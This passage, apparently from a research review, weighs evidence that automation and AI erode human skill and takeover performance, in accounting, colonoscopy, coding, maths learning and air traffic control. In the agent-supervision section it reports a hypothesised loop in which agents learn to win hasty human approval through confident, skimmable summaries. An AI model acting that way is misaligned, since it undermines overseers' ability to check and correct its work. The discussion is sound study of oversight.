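The accountants' knowledge began to fade, or in some cases stopped growing. The firm had appointed one accountant as the software's main user, who took outside courses and taught the others what was new. One colleague recalled paying little attention in these internal sessions because the software already handled the rules. The software could show the reasoning behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked. Managers encouraged outside training but didn't require it, and nobody tested what the accountants knew.

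The accountants checked the software's work less as their knowledge declined. They were legally responsible for the reports but submitted them mostly without reading them, and one copied the software's suggested replies straight into her answers to the tax office. Someone who has forgotten how a figure is calculated will struggle to tell whether it is wrong, and checking less gives her fewer reminders of how the calculation works. By then, doing the task by hand would also have been harder, which was another reason to leave it to the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a similar cycle among the managers, who saw better performance and no visible downside, and so had no business case for enforcing training.

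In 2015 the firm withdrew the software, although nothing had gone wrong with it, because senior managers wanted a single accounting system. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old program. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants did that work in spreadsheets. The main user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards, and much of the remaining expertise was lost.

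Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, which the old software had done automatically. One accountant said they had hardly known it needed doing. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors and produce correct reports. The accountants then studied old client files and tried to reconstruct the program's logic from its spreadsheets. Training became compulsory, and they wrote manuals as they went. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly recovering.

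This case evidence rests largely on what people remembered. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues gave no skill tests, so they could not measure how much skill anyone lost. Practising accountants who reviewed their model of the circles found it relevant to their work, but this review did not test whether each step causes the next. The errors in the balance sheets are firmer evidence, because outsiders found them.

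The case also mixes several kinds of loss. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, had done the work before the software came, and her difficulties look like skill decay. Amy and Mary joined at about the time it arrived and never learned the finer points, which is closer to never-skilling. When the main user resigned, the firm lost knowledge even though no one had forgotten anything. Tax law also changed over the seven years, so even an accountant who remembered everything from 2008 would have had difficulty.

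A manager could have discovered the problem earlier with almost no effort. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked one of the accountants where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report.

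## Does working with AI erode professional skill?

AccComp's software did a whole calculation by itself, whereas the AI tool in the best-known medical study of deskilling only marks suspicious spots on a video screen while a doctor examines the inside of a patient's bowel. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what each spot is. On some days the tool is off and she does the same examination alone, so researchers can check whether her unaided performance changed after the tool was introduced.

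The doctors who perform colonoscopies, called endoscopists, look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that they can remove during the examination. The usual measure of an endoscopist's quality is her *adenoma detection rate*, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but the rate also depends on how many of their patients have adenomas.

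### A fall at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced a detection tool in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

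Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for the patients' sex, age group and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower after the tool arrived. A patient's 28.4 per cent chance of having one found would fall to about 21.5 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 17 to 26 per cent.

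The rate fell much more among the five women, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the fourteen men, from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26.4 per cent, so these five doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. The statistical model includes differences in doctors' usual rates but apparently not in how much those rates changed, so its interval is probably too narrow.

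Rates fell at all four centres, and fell most at the two that started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the larger falls could reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it less easily explains why they fell at all four.

### Patients, workload or habits?

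The equipment switched the tool on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors could not have saved it for difficult patients or for easy ones.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Patients in the later period were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and more of them were men. Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these changes should have opposite effects, and adjusting for them barely changed the estimate. But researchers can adjust only for what the centres recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35 per cent of patients in the earlier period and 40 per cent in the later one, and the model divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over.

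Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. If doctors had already prioritised the most worrying cases, the patients still waiting would have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the suspension as a possible confounder.

The suspension also affects the argument about workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Tired or hurried doctors could well miss more growths. But these figures seem to cover only diagnostic examinations. If some of the increase replaced screening examinations that the same doctors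 would otherwise have done, their total workload rose less than the number of diagnostic examinations did. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors changed. They think people who rely on such a tool become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using a detection tool. A habit of waiting for the tool's marker could carry over to days when the tool is off, but Budzyń and colleagues did not track the doctors' eyes.

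On the days with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had any tool. In an earlier randomised trial, the same tool had raised detection by about a fifth, so with the same doctors and similar patients, detection on those days should have reached about 34 per cent. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the tool was on or off. A change in patients or a heavier schedule would do that, and so would a doctor steering the camera less carefully, because the tool can mark only what appears on camera.

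Budzyń and colleagues use these figures to question trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI. Those trials usually treat the unaided colonoscopies as normal practice, so they exaggerate the benefit of AI if regular use makes doctors worse without it. This is a good point about trial design, but it assumes that the tool caused the fall.

Skill decay in the strict sense is probably the least likely explanation. The 19 doctors averaged about 42 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies each in the first period and 34 in the second, and they did hundreds more with the tool on. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months while still doing the task alone every week. Osmani similarly asks whether they were simply changing their habits. Their patients would be worse off either way, but a changed habit might be much quicker to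 correct than a lost skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter headed *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe the change as "skill reallocation". On their account, doctors who trust the tool to spot growths may spend less attention on spotting and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This is harmless, they argue, provided that hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

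### Longer studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had a detection tool, while they used one, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between late 2021 and mid-2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

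The Norwegian team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma). For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before the tool, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the tool, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between their patients, the less experienced doctors' results before and after the tool did not differ significantly.

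This is better evidence about lasting loss than the Polish study, because it tests people after the tool has gone. But the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case it would hardly have weakened their skill. The result is also too uncertain to rule out a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

The less experienced doctors are the more interesting group because they clearly benefited from the tool. But they were still learning, and what they learned in the about 17 months between their first and last phases could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

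Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days but still used AI on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A bad habit might last only as long as doctors use the tool regularly.

A three-year study at a single centre makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre that had installed detection tools in half its examination rooms. Its endoscopists worked both with and without the tool, much as the Polish doctors did, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had started with high detection rates even seemed to improve.

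Okumura and colleagues did not assign patients to rooms at random, and they matched the two groups imperfectly. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, they say that doctors found invasive cancers in 1.8 per cent of the unaided group and 0.7 per cent of the AI group, and that unmeasured differences between the patients are the more likely reason. They also can't tell how much the doctors learned from the tool and how much they would have learned anyway in three years. Their result is evidence against a large and inevitable loss of skill, but there could still be a small one.

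Trainees who learn with AI might never acquire the skill at all, a risk called never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with and without a detection tool. Those trained with it had better quality measures. The comparison included only six endoscopists, so individual talent could easily have produced the difference, but the result gives no sign of never-skilling.

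A detection tool may be unusually good for learners. It marks a spot, and the trainee examines it and forms her own view, so she can learn from each marker. She has less to do when a program writes the finished work.

### Developers who did not learn the library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in software development in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Both researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Their 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. They had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that handle several jobs at once. None had used it before.

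Shen and Tamkin gave an AI assistant to a random half of the participants. Everyone completed two coding tasks with the library and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read and find faults in code that used it.

The summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills* gives average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI, though news reports often describe it as 17 per cent. It equals 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a single session. According to the software blog Engineer's Codex, the AI group took a median of about 19.5 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 23, a difference that could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on the debugging questions, which matters for supervision because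 a person checking AI-written code mainly has to find its faults.

Participants without AI also made more Trio-specific errors. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, working through these errors apparently helped them understand the library. This fits Bainbridge's claim that people develop working knowledge through use and feedback. When an assistant prevents an error, it also removes the feedback the user would have gotten from it.

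How much people learned was closely related to how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin found six patterns of use, three of which involved enough thought to preserve learning. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, random assignment supports the average effect of AI in this experiment but not the comparison between patterns. Developers who ask conceptual questions may be more curious or more able, and might have scored well with any tool.

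None of these developers knew Trio beforehand, so none of them lost a skill. The result is only an early sign of never-skilling, because a developer who scored badly after one session might learn the library over the next few weeks of work. The experiment also doesn't show what happens to a senior engineer who has written such code for years and now delegates it.

Other learning experiments have had mixed results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to an AI chatbot or without one. Students with the chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice but 17 per cent lower in a later unaided exam. By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests.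 Access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

Together, these results make it unlikely that AI always harms learning. Harm seems more likely when the assistant produces the answer and the learner accepts it. This is consistent with the colonoscopy results, where a tool that only points out areas to examine has not visibly harmed trainees so far.

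### After fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Most adults can already do fractions, so an experiment on fractions might seem closer to a test of skill loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Each session took about 15 minutes.

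In the first experiment, some participants could use the chatbot GPT-5 while solving 12 fraction problems. The chatbot already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then lost access without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. They also skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in the control group.

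Part of that gap came from how Liu and colleagues selected participants for analysis. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This excluded people in the control group who were bad at fractions, but similar people in the AI group could reach three with the chatbot's help. The rule excluded 43 of 163 control participants and only 6 of 191 in the AI group, which probably kept more weak solvers.

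Liu and colleagues acknowledged this flaw and repeated the experiment, this time deciding whom to exclude by a short unaided test at the beginning. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal, and the gap shrank to 6 points, 71 per cent compared with 77. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent compared with 7, was no longer statistically significant. The second experiment gives a better estimate of the effect, which is small on average.

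It was larger for people who said they had mostly asked for answers:

| How participants used AI in the second experiment | Number of people | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for direct answers | 189 | 65 per cent | 13 per cent |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Not at all, though it was available | 37 | 89 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77 per cent | 7 per cent |

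The groups had scored about equally at the start, so a difference in basic ability is not the obvious explanation. But participants again chose how to use the chatbot, and performance on three easy problems is weak evidence of how much effort someone will make on harder ones. A person in a hurry might copy the chatbot's answers and then skip problems once it is unavailable.

Missed practice is a more plausible cause of these results than skill decay. Decay is unlikely because Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day, and adults don't forget school fractions in ten minutes. The control group worked through 11 problems unaided and saw the correct solution whenever they were wrong. They scored about the same at the end as at the beginning, although the problems had gone from one step to three, so in effect they had improved. People who copied answers got much less of this practice.

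Liu and colleagues emphasise reduced persistence as the explanation. They suggest that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they give up sooner when they have to work alone. But skipping problems can explain only part of the gap, because people who had used AI were also wrong more often on the problems they attempted. In the first experiment, the AI group solved about 71 per cent of attempted problems and the control group about 83 per cent. In the second, the figures were about 79 and 83 per cent.

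Wrong answers can come from low effort as well as from low ability. Participants received the same pay regardless of score and were told there was no penalty for mistakes, so they had little reason to struggle with a problem. An endoscopist examining a patient has much more reason to. To separate effort from ability, researchers could pay for correct answers in the final test, or test people again the next day after a few practice problems. If the gap disappeared, that would show participants had kept the skill.

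*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also follows a commercial mathematics platform through the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and reports that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. This extends the evidence from minutes to years, although without random assignment. It too concerns people who are acquiring a skill, whereas supervisors of automation usually need to maintain skills they already have.

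### Does supervising AI agents wear out the supervisor?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out many steps towards a goal, so it takes over far more of a job than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. A coding agent, for example, may plan a change, edit several files and run the tests while a developer approves its actions. The developer's work is then supervisory in Sheridan and Hennessy's sense.

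Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, believe that such work undermines itself. It is a position paper and contains no new data. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To supervise an agent well, a person needs knowledge of the task, sustained attention, critical judgement and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
2. The agent does the work through which people normally exercise these abilities, and it produces more material than anyone can read.
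3. Over time the abilities decline, and the supervisor approves actions she has not really examined.
4. Developers may use such approvals to train or evaluate the next version of the agent.
5. The next version may then become better at winning quick approval, for example with confident summaries that are easy to skim, and this weakens supervision further.

The strongest evidence is that supervisory work is itself difficult. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. These developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and became distant from the code they had to review. Others have described "approval fatigue", in which users who see one permission request after another stop reading them.

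These findings show how people behave while the agent is running. A developer who approves a bad change may still be able to find the fault if asked to debug the code herself. Her failure would then reflect automation bias or lost situation awareness rather than lost skill. Checking less may also be a reasonable use of her limited time if the agent's tests catch most faults, though she will face the consequences when one slips through.

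The evidence for lasting decline is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on critical thinking and overreliance, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. That is unsurprising when the task is easier, and it doesn't show that people have become worse at writing without the model. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' own accounts of tedium and wandering attention. Such accounts are useful for learning what the work is like, but how sharp someone feels may not match how well they do on a test. None of this evidence compares how well agent supervisors perform unaided before and after months of supervising.

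The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, since Bainbridge's argument applies to a developer who no longer writes code much as it did to a plant operator who no longer turned valves. In that argument, skill declines from lack of practice, and supervision matters only because it replaces that practice. A developer who supervises agents in the morning and writes code herself in the afternoon might lose very little.

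The training loop in the last two steps is even more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and give no example of an agent that became harder to supervise because its supervisors had become less skilled. The loop could also occur without skill loss, because skilled supervisors who are tired or busy could send the same misleading approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The work does differ in this way, but the reply supports the view that supervising agents is hard and does not show how much skill people lose by doing it.

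### How to detect a loss that takes years

A randomised experiment can show that AI caused a difference, but researchers can rarely control how someone works for five years. Employers would object to withholding a useful tool, participants would leave, and the tool would change several times. Studies of ordinary work can run for years, but patients, schedules and staff change along with the technology.

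Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. These trials would deal with most of the doubts about patients and workload. But if a period with AI causes a lasting loss of skill, the loss carries over into a later period without AI and distorts the comparison. The researchers would need a long gap between periods, or a group that never used the tool.

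A hospital network that introduces a tool in stages could avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which centres receive it first. Every few months, researchers could show all endoscopists similar recorded examinations, with the tool off, and count the adenomas each one spots. Using recordings would remove the differences between patients, but it would not test how well an endoscopist steers the camera. Researchers could similarly ask developers to find planted faults in unfamiliar code without an agent, and compare them with developers who still write most of their own code.

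Either test should continue for a while after the first unaided attempt. If an endoscopist returns to her old detection rate after a morning without the tool, she had probably changed how she looked at the screen. If she needs weeks of practice, she had lost some of her skill.

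## How do passive monitoring and low workload affect a takeover?

A supervisor can have every skill she needs and still take over badly. If the air traffic controller's automated assistant stops while she is thinking about something else, she has to find out where each flight stands before she can use her skills, and the aircraft keep moving in the meantime.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific. One engine gradually lost power, but the pilot did not notice because the autopilot's corrections removed the usual signs. Once the autopilot was no longer holding the aircraft, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. The crew could evidently still fly, since they saved the aircraft from a far worse position than the one they started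 in, but they had not known that an engine was failing.

Laboratory experiments are good for separating the effects of passive monitoring and low workload from those of skill loss. In most of them, people learn a task, do it with automation and then lose the automation, all in a short time. Arthur and colleagues found almost no skill loss within a day, so something else must explain a slow takeover in such an experiment.

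### Deciding and watching

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. They varied how much control people kept over those decisions. When the expert system failed, people who had been working with it took longer to decide by themselves, and the delay was associated with poor situation awareness. People who had kept an intermediate share of control stayed better informed and recovered better.

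Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only approves a program's choices has fewer decisions of her own to remember, and Bainbridge thought operators relied on such memories. Similarly, in memory experiments with word lists, people remember words they produced themselves better than words they merely read.

Pilots also seem to stay more alert when they keep the final decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with partial automation, in which the computer located and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation. The monitoring task measured their attention while the automation was working, so the result is only indirect evidence about a takeover.

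Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to plan. Depending on the condition, the computer could help to monitor the boxes, generate strategies, select one or carry it out. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the students had to take over completely three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation and asked the students what was happening in it.

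While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out their plans. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies, possibly because this overloaded them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which seems to be the fuller account of the same experiment, reports that students recovered worse in takeovers if the computer had been carrying out the actions, even though this help had been the most useful while the automation worked.

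In the same article, students had higher situation awareness when the computer selected the option, whereas Endsley and Kiris had found lower awareness when people gave up control. One explanation is that the boxes were the students' only task, so they could use the attention they saved to look at the screen. This advantage tended to disappear in later experiments with a second task. Supervisors at work usually have a second task, and often got the automation so that they could do it.

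How long a takeover lasts depends on whether it ends when a person has control or when they understand the situation. In one driving simulation, drivers got a warning either five or seven seconds before reaching an obstacle. They could take control within a couple of seconds either way, but with five seconds' warning they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Similarly, a controller can take back a list of tasks with one click and then need several minutes to learn what is on it.

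### Controllers who only monitor

In one simulation, 18 working air traffic controllers handled traffic under Free Flight, a proposed arrangement that would give pilots more freedom to choose their routes and leave controllers mainly monitoring. The controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored than when they actively controlled the traffic, and worse in heavy traffic than in moderate traffic. The researchers recommended that controllers keep authority over aircraft separation.

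In another simulation, controllers worked four half-hour scenarios. They felt that their workload was lower when they were monitoring, but their situation awareness was also lower, and it fell further as traffic demands increased. They did not notice this difference in awareness. This is a problem for any procedure that relies on controllers to say when they have lost track of the traffic, because they may feel ready to take over when they aren't.

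Both simulations show that experienced people can miss things while monitoring that they would catch while controlling, but neither tests what happens after an assistant fails. A controller who has missed a conflict will start a takeover with less time to resolve it.

### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, use the term *lumberjack effect* for the idea that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. They had tested this idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, ranking each experiment's conditions by *degree of automation*. The degree rises when a machine does more of one of four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or takes on a later one.

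Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the results as well as the levels of automation, counting only statistically significant differences in the results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 would mean that it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
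|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with worse performance in five of the nine experiments with a takeover and with better performance in one. The other three showed no clear relationship. These figures show how consistently the effects appeared, but not how many seconds a failure adds or how many mistakes it causes.

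The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that compared automation for gathering or analysing information with automation that also selected or carried out actions. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but this is an average of two results, because only two of the six experiments included a takeover. Both used students. The researchers concluded that people should keep some part in deciding and acting where takeovers are a serious concern. This advice is sensible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but it rests on much less evidence than you might expect from such a large correlation.

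Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object to the reliance on students. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Two tested military personnel, one on a task unrelated to their expertise and the other on futuristic scenarios. The other two tested airline pilots and en-route controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning see little support for the lumberjack effect in these four experiments.

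Of the four experiments with professionals, only Metzger and Parasuraman's measured a takeover. In it, 20 controllers used an aid for detecting conflicts. When the aid was unreliable, they did somewhat worse with it than by hand, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The four experiments therefore provide hardly any evidence about takeovers.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a more realistic test. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not reduce their workload or harm their performance when something failed, and their situation awareness rose.

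Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best objection is that a valve in the plant failed to close, while the computer supporting the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns crews who lose that support or get wrong advice from it. Better support should, if anything, help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

They also doubt the measure of situation awareness, which asked crews how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real effect on failure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not measure routine performance, so they could not show whether it trades off against performance during failures.

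The crews reported more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. They may be right, but it is hard to know how much more. The monitoring controllers did not notice a loss of awareness that researchers could measure, so people may overestimate or underestimate their own readiness.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. They are right that nobody has clearly demonstrated the lumberjack effect in experienced crews doing realistic work. But an experiment in which the support never failed can't show that such crews are immune to it. Experience might help a crew quickly work out the state of the plant, or the crew might have stopped checking after years of reliable automation. To find out, researchers would have to switch off the support partway through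 a procedure, without warning, and observe how the crew performs. Wickens and colleagues also regard the question as open.

### Too much to do at once

When the assistant stops and its unfinished tasks come back to the controller, her problem is *overload*, meaning more demands than she can meet in the time she has.

US aviation researchers studied overload by re-creating real incidents in which controllers had let aircraft get too close together. The controllers' workload was higher at the moment of the error than at another point in the same re-creation. When workload was high, they seemed to pay less attention to some aircraft so they could track the more important ones. This is reasonable, but it works only if the controller already knows which aircraft are important, and someone who has been out of the loop may not.

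A person can be overloaded before anything fails. Kaber and Endsley note that someone monitoring automation often has less to do than a manual operator but more to watch. If an assistant handles thirty small tasks, the controller no longer has to do them, but she has thirty things to check if she is also responsible for them.

### Too little to do

*Underload* occurs when work demands so little that attention slackens. It makes a takeover harder because the supervisor misses information beforehand that she will need. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots thought about unrelated things far more often with the autopilot on than when they flew by hand.

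Attention might slacken for at least two reasons. People get worse at noticing rare events when they watch for a long time, which researchers call a *vigilance decrement*. They may also become *complacent*, trusting the automation too much and checking it too little. A break might restore a tired watcher, but it won't do much for someone who is well rested and sees no reason to check the automation.

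Young and Stanton have proposed a third explanation, that the capacity for attention itself shrinks when demand is low. If they are right, an emergency could overload a controller after a quiet hour, even though she could have managed it on a busier day. Researchers could test this by sounding an alarm some minutes before the emergency. If the controller was merely bored, she should be fully alert by the time the emergency begins. If she still does worse than a colleague who has been busy and who knows just as much about the traffic, her capacity may have shrunk.

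A late response alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. In another driving simulation, drivers using automation reacted to critical events only after an alarm sounded, much later than when they drove manually. They may have lost track of the road, or they may have been relying on the alarm to signal when to act.

Automation also does not reliably lower workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Watching for a machine's rare mistakes can be hard work, so designers cannot assume that a supervisor who does little is underloaded.

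### Is moderate workload best?

Loosely speaking, people probably perform best with a moderate amount of work. Someone with nothing to do stops looking, and someone with forty urgent tasks will drop a few. But this idea is much harder to use as a rule for designing jobs.

To find out whether performance peaks at a middle level of demand, researchers need to test at least three levels on the same task without changing the person's role. The Free Flight simulation had moderate and heavy traffic but no quiet condition, so it could show only the decline under heavy traffic. Comparisons between controlling and monitoring include lighter work, but they also change the person's role.

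In the half-hour scenarios, controllers who monitored felt less loaded and knew less about the traffic. When traffic increased, their awareness fell further. If the problem were simply underload, more traffic should have helped, at least at first. The extra traffic gave them more to watch but no more decisions to make, and making decisions may be what keeps a controller informed.

Researchers also use "workload" to mean different things. They may count the aircraft in a sector, ask people to rate their own mental effort, or add a second task to measure spare capacity. These measures need not agree. Even among the 12 experiments in the meta-analysis that asked for ratings, more automation went with lower ratings in six, higher ratings in two and no clear change in four. If "moderate" just means whatever workload produced the best performance, the claim is also circular, and no result could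 count against it.

None of this evidence establishes a general threshold. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) treats a controller's load as a continuum and describes air traffic control as having no typical workload profile. Workload patterns, and probably the quality of monitoring, differ between en-route centres, approach control and towers, and from one centre to another. Ten aircraft might be a light load on parallel routes in good weather but too many on crossing routes in a storm. A trainee and a veteran who both rate their workload at 50 out of 100 are also not describing the same traffic. A threshold measured in one control room therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, let alone in a power station or a software team.

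Average workload can also hide periods of very low and very high workload. A controller who has fifty dull minutes and then ten frantic ones averages a moderate workload for the hour, although she never worked at a moderate level. To set a usable limit, an employer would have to measure workload minute by minute at each position and check how well controllers there detect problems and take over at different workload levels.

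### When to help

When workload peaks, assistance should leave the controller enough time for the tasks that only she should do. The assistant should therefore take over whole tasks, preferably routine ones that don't directly affect aircraft separation. Suggestions are less useful then, because she has to read and judge them. The students in Kaber and Endsley's study processed fewer boxes when the computer helped with the planning. The controller will also know less about any task she has handed over, so if the assistant fails, she will need a short account of what it has and hasn't finished.

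In a quiet period the controller already has enough time, so taking more work from her gains very little. Giving her work then is meant to keep her informed about the traffic, and it also gives her practice against long-term skill decay. The work has to involve decisions about the flights actually in her sector, because unrelated paperwork might keep her awake but would teach her nothing about the traffic.

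The number of tasks an assistant completes is a poor measure of how well it helps, because it can complete many easy tasks in quiet periods, when the controller has the most time to do them herself. If a rush is forecast for four o'clock, it would probably be better for her to coordinate the handovers herself from half past three. She would then know most of the flights by the time the assistant began to take routine tasks from her, and would have less to catch up on if it stopped.

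## How does adaptive delegation decide who does a task?

An automated assistant that takes over routine tasks at busy times and leaves them to the controller at quiet times needs a rule for when to switch. The rule must specify what triggers a switch and whether the controller or the assistant makes it.

### What can set off a change

The simplest trigger is an event. For example, an assistant could start assigning standard arrival routes whenever a sector holds more than 12 aircraft, and return every task to the controller when a pilot declares an emergency. A controller can learn this rule in a minute and will always know what the assistant will do next. But an aircraft count doesn't account for who is working the sector or how hard she is finding it.

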